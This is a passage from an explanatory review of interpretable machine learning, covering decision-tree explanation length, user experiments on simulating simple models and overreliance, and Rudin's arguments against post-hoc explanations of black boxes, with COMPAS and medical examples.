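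In an extreme case, a model predicts "yes" if a patient has any of ten symptoms. A tree for this rule has to test the symptoms one after another, so a patient who has only the last symptom goes through ten tests, although that symptom alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree for such a rule has a path like this, so no better algorithm could avoid it. The same model written as a rule set has ten rules with one condition each.

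The researchers also examined published trees, including several from work on optimal sparse trees. OSDT is the predecessor of GOSDT. The two Monk 2 trees are those Rudin and colleagues compared.

| Data | Algorithm | Paths with an unnecessary feature | Average share of unnecessary features on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | OSDT | 3 of 5 | 33% |
| Monk 1 | OSDT | 4 of 7 | 33% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 6 of 8 | 43% |
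| Monk 2 | GOSDT | 5 of 9 | 31% |
| Monk 2 | CART | 10 of 16 | 33% |

On Monk 2, optimisation made the tree much smaller but hardly reduced the proportion of affected paths. All 24 example trees that the researchers list from textbooks, surveys and other publications have at least one such path. The researchers also fitted new trees with two programs. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths were affected with Interpretable AI, a commercial program that they limited to a depth of six, and 46.9 per cent with ITI, an older program. Very deep trees were much worse. In one tree for thyroid data, a path has a length of 40, although five or six features are enough to guarantee its prediction.

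Dropping features one by one removes the unnecessary ones. Doing this for a whole tree from Interpretable AI took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to fit the tree. Unlike LIME or SHAP, this method guarantees that the remaining features are sufficient.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends on that definition, because the tree is still simulatable in Lipton's sense. Someone who follows the path to leaf 7 gets the right prediction and needs every test on the way to find the next one. Marques-Silva accepts that unnecessary features do not make a path incorrect.

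The results do refute the claim that the path is the best explanation. A reader may assume that every condition on it mattered. Someone at leaf 7 might think that acquiring B or D could change the "yes", when neither could. Izza and colleagues worry about the same mistake in medicine, where unnecessary conditions could draw a doctor's attention away from the symptoms that decided the diagnosis.

Marques-Silva rejects the claim that a few extra conditions do no harm in a small tree, because the same argument would allow listing all the features as the explanation. This objection goes too far for the COMPAS tree, where the affected paths contain one unnecessary feature for every two useful ones and a reader can check the whole tree in a minute, but it is fair for a path of length 40. Izza and colleagues end with a different argument for trees, which is that a computer can quickly find exact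 reasons for their predictions, even when the paths are long.

A reason counts as sufficient only if it holds for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 40 years of employment. Some reasons would be shorter if the algorithm ignored these impossible cases. Izza and colleagues describe a version for decision trees that can do this, but someone first has to specify which combinations are impossible.

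### Reasons that usually hold

Sufficient reasons can be long. A probabilistic reason, which makes the prediction very likely rather than certain, can be shorter. In the counting example, being 22 is enough to give a prediction of arrest with a probability of 80 per cent. For decision trees, however, probabilistic reasons are harder to find than exact ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews results showing that an algorithm can quickly find a minimal reason that always holds, but that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard.

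A probabilistic reason, unlike an exact one, can stop being sufficient when we add more inputs. For example, the three-rule model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old woman with five prior offences. If we know only her age, the probability of this prediction is 80 per cent, because the model predicts arrest for all 19-year-old men and for 19-year-old women with six of the ten possible records. If we also know her sex, the probability falls to 60 per cent. Dropping features one at a time is therefore not a reliable test for probabilistic reasons, because a set of inputs can fail even when a subset of it passes.

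According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), the smallest exact reason is easy to find for a linear model, but the size of the smallest probabilistic reason is hard to compute exactly. This does not rule out fast approximations. Earlier work showed that for trees, approximation is hard as well.

Combining simple models can also make what-if questions hard to answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that two linear models are enough to make it hard to find the smallest change, or even to check whether a given reason is sufficient. Ensembles of trees are less sensitive, since both problems can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, although the running time can grow steeply with each added tree. This helps little with a forest of several hundred trees, but a developer who adds a second or third small tree to a model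 keeps some of the benefits of a single one.

### Changing the input and changing the world

All these questions are about what the model would output if somebody entered different values, which can differ from what would happen if the facts themselves changed. If a court sealed one of the 22-year-old man's two prior offences, the three-rule model would predict no arrest, but he would be as likely to offend as before.

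The best-known example is the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. According to Weld and Bansal, Caruana and colleagues had fitted an additive model with 56 terms, some of them for pairs of features, and the graph for asthma showed the pattern.

Suppose a doctor uses the model to check how a patient's predicted risk would change if the patient did not have asthma. The predicted risk would be higher. This correctly describes the model's output, and it may even be a good prediction for patients who get the usual care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would change that care, and the asthma patients it sent home would lose the treatment that had made their scores low. High accuracy on test cases would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received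 the treatment too.

The graph for age raises similar doubts. Predicted risk is low and steady below 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops again after 100. The model therefore predicts a lower risk for a patient of 101 than for an otherwise identical patient of 99, although turning 100 doesn't make anyone healthier. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat patients less aggressively from their mid-eighties and more aggressively once they have reached 100. If so, the curve partly reflects how doctors treat patients of different ages.

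Doctors can redraw the curve for age or set the asthma term to zero. With the asthma term at zero, the model predicts the same risk for asthma patients as for otherwise similar patients without asthma, which is probably still too low for those who go untreated. Weld and Bansal also suggest adding a feature that records whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, and then refitting the model. They expect that asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. This requires that the hospital recorded such visits and that the data include enough asthma patients who had not seen a specialist.

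## What people can do with simple models in experiments

A careful reader can simulate the three-rule recidivism model and work out what would reverse its predictions. Experiments show how often people can do this with other simple models, and whether doing so improves the decisions they make with a model's help.

### Tree rules and linear weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two kinds of simple model in an experiment with 340 people from an online panel. They trained one neural network to rate wines as high or low quality and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each from six features, such as a wine's alcohol content. They then approximated each network with a small decision tree and with a linear model. Some participants saw the tree, some saw the linear model's weights, and some saw one or the other at random on each trial.

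In the first 40 trials, participants predicted the network's output and then learned the correct answer. The screen labeled the two classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms was little help. Participants saw the tree or the weights on some trials and relied on memory on others. In another 40 trials, they had to find the smallest change to one feature that would change the network's output. Altogether they gave about 27,000 answers.

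With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine. From memory, they were right only 63.9 per cent of the time on both, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People who had learned weights did about equally well whether they could see the weights or had to recall them. For wine, they were right 72.3 per cent of the time from memory, well ahead of those who had to recall a tree. For mushrooms, they were right only 65.6 per cent of the time even with the weights in view.

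Neither form was better overall. The researchers suggest that trees did well on the mushroom data because its features have a less linear relationship with the outcome, and a tree can express nonlinear relationships that a set of weights cannot. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

The researchers chose cases so that the simple model agreed with the network nine times out of ten, so someone who followed the tree or the weights perfectly would have scored 90 per cent. People who could see the tree scored 11 to 15 points less than this, although it had only two or three levels. Misreading may not explain the whole gap, because the instructions warned that the simple model could differ from the network, and some people may have overruled it.

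Model size made no significant difference within the range tested. People did about as well with a three-level tree as with a two-level one, and with six weights as with three. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a few comprehension questions, so an unselected group would probably have done worse.

### How people worked out their answers

Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud during similar tasks. With a tree, the students started at the top and followed the branches, comparing one value with one threshold at a time.

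When the model had weights, some students did a rough calculation, multiplying the most important features by their weights, adding the results, and checking whether the total was above or below zero. This was hardest when the total was close to zero. Others avoided the arithmetic. The screen showed each value as a bar, so they looked for long bars and remembered only whether each feature's weight was positive or negative.

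These strategies suggest why the tree was harder to recall than to read. To follow a tree from memory, a person must remember the feature and the threshold at every test on the path, and one mistake can lead down the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold at that point was 0.72. With weights, people who forget an exact size or a minor feature will often still get the right answer. Another student judged mushrooms mainly by remembering that width counted in one direction and height in the other.

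People who use a decision tree should therefore probably keep it in front of them, for example on a printed card. They can remember a rough version of a linear model, but that may not be good enough when they need the risk itself, as with the stroke and seizure scores.

### Finding a change that works

People did worse on the what-if trials than on plain prediction. For wine, people with weights changed the network's output 43.6 per cent of the time, and people with a tree 26.8 per cent. For mushrooms, the two forms did not differ significantly. The gap between the two tasks overstates how much harder the what-if trials were, because a guess between two classes is right half the time, while a random change to one of six features is less likely to succeed.

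Still, the task involves more steps. With weights, a person has to estimate the total, choose a feature, and divide the total by that feature's weight. One student with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height worked out that the height had to fall by a little over 3. Sometimes the chosen feature cannot change enough to reverse the result. Another student lowered a wine's alcohol content to the minimum and found that the weight for alcohol was too small.

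With a tree, students usually moved a value across the threshold at the top or at the last test before the leaf. Crossing the top threshold is easy, but it sends the case down a different branch, which may end in the same prediction. Students with either form sometimes repeated a change from an earlier trial.

The researchers could not observe these strategies in the main experiment, so they estimated them with CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person with limited memory and time. For each trial, CoXAM picks a strategy by weighing its expected accuracy against the time it takes. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match each participant's answers. When it simulated participants as a group, its accuracy across conditions correlated closely with theirs on the prediction task (0.91) and less closely on what-if questions (0.72). The researchers estimated from the simulation that people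 with a tree reused an earlier change in about 43 per cent of what-if trials. This was quick but worked only a fifth to a third of the time.

CoXAM also suggests that part of the difficulty arose because the tree did not always match the network. For wine, moving a value across one of the thresholds in the tree people saw changed the tree's output 61 per cent of the time, but the network's only 33 per cent. Suppose the tree splits wines at 11 per cent alcohol, while the network's output for a particular wine changes at 11.5 per cent. Someone who raises the alcohol to 11.1 per cent has read the tree correctly but fails to change the network's output. In the experiment, people with trees tended to make small changes, probably because they remembered the thresholds.

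This kind of failure cannot happen when the tree itself makes the predictions, so the experiment probably understates how well people can answer what-if questions about an interpretable model. But by CoXAM's estimates, even the tree's own output changed in only 61 to 69 per cent of the trials in which people crossed a threshold while they could see the tree.

### Earlier results for trees and arithmetic

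In 2019, Slack and colleagues found a clearer advantage for trees. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three hidden units. For each model, they calculated the yes-or-no output for one input and then answered a what-if question, such as what the output would be if *a* were −89 instead of −85. The table covers the 930 people, out of 1,000, who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly.

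| Model | Simulation correct | What-if question correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone guessing would have a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right and a 25 per cent chance of getting both right. People did no better than chance on what-if questions about the neural network. They simulated the network almost as well as they simulated the logistic regression, and the difference was not statistically significant. But some took more than half an hour to simulate the network, which was far smaller than any in practical use.

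Weld and Bansal claim that people can find it easier to answer what-if questions about a linear model than to simulate it. With logistic regression, participants spent much less time on the what-if questions than on the simulation, but they were no more accurate. Some may have carried over a mistake from the simulation, because the screen showed their earlier working and gave them no space to redo it.

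The presentation of the models helps explain why trees had such a clear advantage here but not in the wine and mushroom experiment. Slack and colleagues showed the tree as a diagram but the logistic regression as a worksheet, on which participants had to multiply each input by a decimal weight, add up the results, and put the total into a formula with an exponent. They could not judge the answer by eye, the way people could with Rawshan and colleagues' bars.

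Practice and memory also mattered. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study saw each model only once, while those in Rawshan and colleagues' study had 40 trials with feedback to learn roughly what the weights did. Participants could also see the 2019 tree at all times. In the 2026 experiment, weights had a significant advantage only when people worked from memory or had to find a change themselves.

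The two what-if tasks also differ. Slack and colleagues (2019) told people what had changed and asked for the new output, which for a tree means following a second path. Rawshan and colleagues gave people the output they wanted and asked for a change that would produce it. Trees worked well for the 2019 task, which people did as accurately as plain simulation. A developer who says that a tree supports what-if questions should say which kind.

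### What slows people down in a rule set

Lage and colleagues, also in 2019, varied the rules themselves instead of comparing types of model. They wrote rule sets about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, and matching ones about medicines, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be that a grumpy alien wants vegetables or dairy products when it is rainy. Participants had to choose a suitable food, check a suggested one, or decide whether a change in the circumstances would affect whether the suggested food was suitable.

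The researchers ran six experiments with 150 people each, but they analysed the answers of only 367 of the 900, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who had already shown that they could use a rule set. The researchers asked them to put accuracy before speed, and none of the variations in the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They affected the time that people took to reach a correct answer:

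| Change to the rule set | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second longer |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1 to 2 seconds longer, not significant |

The new concepts are cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that recur in several rules. People were slower when these combinations were named, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. The researchers suggest this is because a separate definition makes the text harder to scan, or because one long line takes less time than two short ones.

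The design may also have put names at a disadvantage. Each named concept appeared only twice, and every question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to become familiar with a name.

The small effect of repetition is useful to people who design algorithms, because some methods for fitting rule sets try to keep the rules from overlapping, partly to make them easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest focusing instead on the length of the rule set and how it introduces new concepts. Overlap can still matter for a different reason, as in the crab model, where people have to add the weights of every rule that applies.

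What-if questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than plain simulation and produced more mistakes. Lage and colleagues think that people worked through the rules for the original case and then again for the changed one. But Slack and colleagues' participants were as accurate on what-if questions about a tree as on simulation. In Lage and colleagues' version, people had to compare two results, so a mistake in either one could make the answer wrong.

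### Predicting apartment prices with a model's help

These experiments all measure whether people understand a model, but a bank or hospital will care more about the decisions people make with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied both understanding and decisions in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

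The simplest version of the model uses only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this model predicts a price of $1,015,000. Another version uses eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. For each version, some people saw the weights (the "clear" model) and others saw only the predicted price (the "hidden" model). Except for one unusual case, the researchers used apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

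In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth of them had no model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 other people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people.

The next table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the reported test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

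| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: clear two-feature model against the other three versions | 0.9 better | 1.0 better |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments: clear two-feature against hidden eight-feature model | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
| Estimating the prices of ordinary apartments: any model against none | 1.1 better | 1.0 better |
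| Correcting the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms: clear against hidden models | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse |

The clear two-feature model was much easier to simulate, as advocates of simple models would expect. But people who saw it followed its advice no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because on average the model's prices for ordinary apartments were more accurate than people's own estimates. Those estimates changed a lot when people had a model, but little or not at all when they could also see inside it.

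Showing people the model's weights did not always make it easier to simulate. People who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing its predictions than the other three groups combined, by about 0.6 standard deviations in both experiments. They also made the least accurate price estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Eight weights is a small number for a linear model, so a developer can't assume that printing the formula will help.

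The third experiment used a different measure of how far people follow advice. Another 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard of the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The "weight of advice" is how far a person's estimate moves toward the model's prediction, as a share of the initial gap between the two. If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5. Again, people followed the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model to a similar degree.

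The researchers had planned to ask for each first estimate just before showing the prediction, but they changed the order after a pilot study. In the pilot, people who had seen the clear two-feature model on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned how much each bathroom and square foot added to the predicted price. This fits Rawshan and colleagues' finding that people learn weights easily. It also suggests that people could use what they learned from a simple model when they don't have it at hand, a benefit the main measures don't capture.

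### Overlooking a large mistake

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature model predicts about $1.5 million. People in every group that had a model overestimated the price compared with those who had none. Those who could see the weights corrected the model less than those who could not, although the weights showed where the high price came from.

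One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People who could see the model's weights and people who couldn't did not differ significantly in how far they departed from that prediction. In both experiments, people given any model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Having a model therefore affected errors on this apartment more than seeing its weights did.

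Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who saw the weights may have been so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Or they may have correctly worked out the model's high price and then kept their own estimate too close to it. In the third experiment, where people saw their own earlier estimate instead, the clear and hidden groups corrected the mistakes about equally well.

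The fourth experiment tested these ideas with 800 people and the two-feature model. This time, participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess of their own to stick to. Some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One of the two unusual apartments was stranger than before, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the weights, by about 0.35 standard deviations for both apartments. With the warning, the differences were close to zero for one apartment and 0.16 for the other, and neither was significant. The warning also made people correct the model more overall. This supports the explanation that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. It also suggests a simple remedy, since software can compare each new case with the training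 data and flag the unusual ones.

The result applies to people who see a model and a case at the same time and have to decide quickly. A readable model can still help people find mistakes. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights and used that weakness to invent the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A developer or auditor can examine a model in the same way before anyone uses it, just as doctors could notice the strange effect of asthma in the pneumonia model.

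Each experiment also included only two unusual apartments, and all of them had too many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may have distrusted a model that ignored six of the eight features they could see, and that trees or rule lists might give different results.

### One model in two forms

The form of a simple model can affect how much people rely on it, even if its predictions stay the same. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model either as a set of "and" and "or" rules or as a point score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by replacing its whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

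This is a problem for scoring systems, which use small whole numbers to make them easy to check. People may accept a total because it is easy to add up, without asking whether it makes sense. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, conclude that transparency alone is not enough to make people rely on a model to the right degree and can currently be counterproductive. But transparency does not always cause overreliance. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, showing people the weights did not make them follow ordinary predictions more closely. Overreliance seems to depend on the form of the model and on how unusual the case is.

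### Professionals and practice

Most of these participants were members of the public who worked for a small payment on subjects they knew little about, or with inputs that had no meaning. The artificial material stops people from answering from their own knowledge instead of from the model. But it also removes the ability to judge whether a rule makes sense, which might help a professional most.

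The amount of practice differs just as much between experiments and everyday use. Lage and colleagues gave participants three to six practice questions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave them three to ten practice apartments. A nurse who adds up the same score several times a day will soon have more experience than any of these participants. That experience should make simulation faster and more accurate, but it might also make people less likely to notice an unusual case.

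*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees got advice from either an interpretable or an uninterpretable model. According to MIT Sloan, they were more likely to accept the advice of the uninterpretable model, which was harder to question.

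Employees who can see how a model works can reject its poor recommendations, as its supporters intend. But if they reject a good recommendation because a single rule looks odd, they make a worse decision than somebody who could not see the rule. The paper's title indicates that performance may suffer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people did worse when they departed from a model that was usually better than they were, but in their experiments people departed from it about as much whether or not they could see inside it.

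Machine learning specialists also take shortcuts when an explanation is available. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate than those without. The experiment tested tools for examining a model, not models that people could work through by hand.

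Some studies of professionals measure what they like instead of what they can do. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared several kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They strongly preferred written explanations from a language model. This result is weak evidence about simple models because all the explanations were post-hoc, and a preference for fluent text doesn't show that clinicians could predict the model's output or notice its mistakes.

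Being able to edit a model may help people understand it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared people who could only read a decision tree with people who could also rewrite its rules. The tree approximated a neural network, and rewriting the rules also changed the network. Among the 43 participants, those who could edit the rules understood the model better. The researchers attribute this partly to people's known tendency to remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

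Editing can also make a model less accurate. In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues gave 14 students a ready-made set of rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the ready-made ones were more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The students were confident about which features should matter but unsure where to put the thresholds, for example at what blood pressure the risk of heart disease rises. The researchers added a function that adjusts the thresholds or rearranges the tree on request. With this help, people in the main study made fewer edits and took less time. Their models stayed close to their initial beliefs and were almost as accurate as the best available.

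## The case against explaining a black box afterwards, and the replies

The experiments show that people can misread a simple model or follow it too closely. Rudin's case for using one anyway depends partly on the claim that a black box with a post-hoc explanation is worse. Whether black boxes predict better is a separate question. Most of Rudin's other arguments concern errors and omissions in explanations, and what happens when officials have to work with a score without seeing how it was calculated.

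### Right nine times out of ten

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, the developer could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. An explanation that accompanies a black box must therefore sometimes disagree with it. In Rudin's example, the two agree 90 per cent of the time. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

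The first step applies to surrogate models, such as a small tree trained to imitate a network, but not to every post-hoc explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a single decision and can be exactly true. If a lender tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt, anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the lower figure. The explanation could not replace the model, because it covers only one application.

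The step from "imperfect" to "untrustworthy" is weaker. Suppose a lender's surrogate tree agrees with its network on 900 of 1,000 applications. The lender has both outputs for every application, so it can find the 100 on which they differ and withhold the tree's explanation for those. The tree and the network can still reach the same answer from different features, so some of the other 900 explanations may be misleading.

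Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An approximation is useful to people who know where it fails, but it can mislead others. In the paper's example, a person hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. If the creature turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" fits both judgements, so a linear explanation fitted to small changes will be wrong about larger ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test how far their approximations hold. Without such tests, a defendant who receives a list of weights cannot know when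 to stop relying on it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends approximations for a different purpose, arguing that scientists can gain real understanding of a phenomenon from "carefully bounded approximations", even if these are not completely true. A scientist can follow up a rough account with an experiment, but a person refused bail needs to know what decided that one case.

Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, assumes that only an explanation can justify trust. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that testing can be enough. Astronomers who photograph black holes with a worldwide network of radio telescopes collect data faster than they can analyse them, and opaque machine learning methods might speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder would accept such a method if its training data cover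 a wide range of physically reasonable cases, researchers keep track of its possible biases, and it has first worked on objects astronomers have already studied by other means.

These conditions are stricter than an ordinary test on held-out cases. In one of Doboszewski and Elder's examples, a model trained on simulated universes could estimate the density of matter from a single galaxy to within about 10 per cent. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and its opacity made it hard to tell why. Doboszewski and Elder also accept good reasons to prefer interpretable models in cases like COMPAS, since opacity makes it hard to tell whether a particular decision was fair. A defendant may be entitled to more than test results showing how often the model is right.

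### ProPublica, COMPAS and race

An explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on features that the model does not use. Rudin believes this happened in 2016, when ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race had a weight even after accounting for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

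A small invented example shows how this conclusion can go wrong. Suppose a secret score depends only on age: it is 8 at age 20, 3 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. In the available records, everyone in group A is 20 or 40 and everyone in group B is 30. The formula

score = 14 − 0.3 × age − 2 (if the person is in group B)

reproduces every score in the records exactly. It appears to show that the score favours group B, although the score ignores group. The weight of −2 only makes up for the fact that the true relationship with age is a curve and the formula uses a straight line.

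According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets her group has used. COMPAS might therefore depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this may also be the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis. This shows that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but it doesn't show that COMPAS treats people equally.

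Access to the score would have settled the narrower question. In the invented example, anyone who could enter the details of a 20-year-old from group B would get a score of 8, while the formula gives 6. Outsiders could not run such tests on COMPAS. Rudin proposes calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would have prevented the mistaken inference but kept the formula as a description of the scores.

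Rudin adds that bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. A recent health study supports this only in part. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a US survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. With the same threshold for men and women, an additive model with terms for pairs of features found 89.0 per cent of the cases among men but only 75.4 per cent among women. XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, had almost the same gap, and the researchers could measure it from the outputs alone.

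The additive model was more helpful for understanding the gap. Its terms showed that sex affected the prediction partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4, and also adding a separate constant for each sex reduced it to 1. But using separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, for both XGBoost and the additive model.

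### A husky and a flute

Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one highlighting the pixels that matter for the label "Siberian husky" and the other those that matter for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. A user can see which parts of the picture affect the network's output, but not how the network uses them. Rudin criticises researchers for usually printing only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing even if the maps for wrong labels are identical.

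Researchers could fix the last problem by printing several maps. Even an incomplete explanation can also expose a mistake. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. A map could reveal such a mistake by highlighting the printed word, but the diagnosis could still be unsound if the map highlighted the lungs.

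How much an explanation can leave out depends on what people need to do with it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and used two neural networks, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted from tabular data whether a person earned over $50,000. The students predicted a network's outputs first without explanations, then again either with explanations or after studying explained examples. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so the students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

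On the tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews it raised accuracy by one point, which was not significant. None of the four other methods produced a significant gain on either type of data. If no method worked and the ten comparisons (five methods on two types of data) were independent, at least one result as strong as LIME's would appear by chance about 13 per cent of the time. The study is therefore modest evidence that a post-hoc explanation can help with tabular models. It did not include an interpretable model for comparison.

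In one failure, the explanations did not indicate that editing a review would change the network's rating. The network had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the students had to predict its rating after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". One method, Anchor, gave the rule that a review containing "bittersweet" was very likely to be rated positive, which did not apply to the new version. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, three of which had changed, so it did not suggest a negative rating either. The new rating was negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

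The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, so developers cannot rely on such ratings to tell whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs.

### Facts that the model does not have

A judge may know something that is not in the data, such as that a crime was much worse than the formal charge. Rudin argues that a judge cannot easily decide how much to adjust a score for such a fact without seeing what the score already includes. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to combine with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

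The company could solve that problem by publishing the list of inputs, without changing the model. A readable point score would also help the judge weigh the new fact. If one prior offence is worth two points, the judge can ask whether the new fact matters more or less than that. The answer would still be a guess, because people charged with serious crimes may also have longer records, which the score already counts. The three-rule recidivism model helps less. It predicts no arrest for a man of 30 with no prior offences, and its rules don't show how serious the current crime would have to be to change that prediction. A developer who wants the model to account for seriousness has to record it and refit the model.

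Even when people can see that a model leaves something out, they may not adjust well for it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights corrected its price for an unusual apartment less than people who could not see them.

### Mistakes in long forms

If people enter each of the 130 or so COMPAS inputs wrongly one per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

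1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup> ≈ 73 per cent.

If each input independently has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error in the recidivism model's three inputs is 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 3 per cent. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine bail decisions, so two people with identical histories may be treated differently.

The calculation counts forms that contain mistakes, not wrong decisions. One wrong answer among 130 may hardly change the total, but entering one prior offence instead of two for a 22-year-old reverses the three-rule model's prediction. The gap in wrong decisions is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 73 and 3 per cent.

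The length of the form also need not be related to how readable the model is. A neural network with three inputs would have mistakes on 3 per cent of its forms, compared with 73 per cent for a public checklist with 130 items. Secrecy makes the mistakes harder to correct, because a defendant who finds one cannot show that it affected the score. An explanation may not help, since it can be wrong too. Rudin points out that adding one gives the developer two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

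### Changes that an applicant could make

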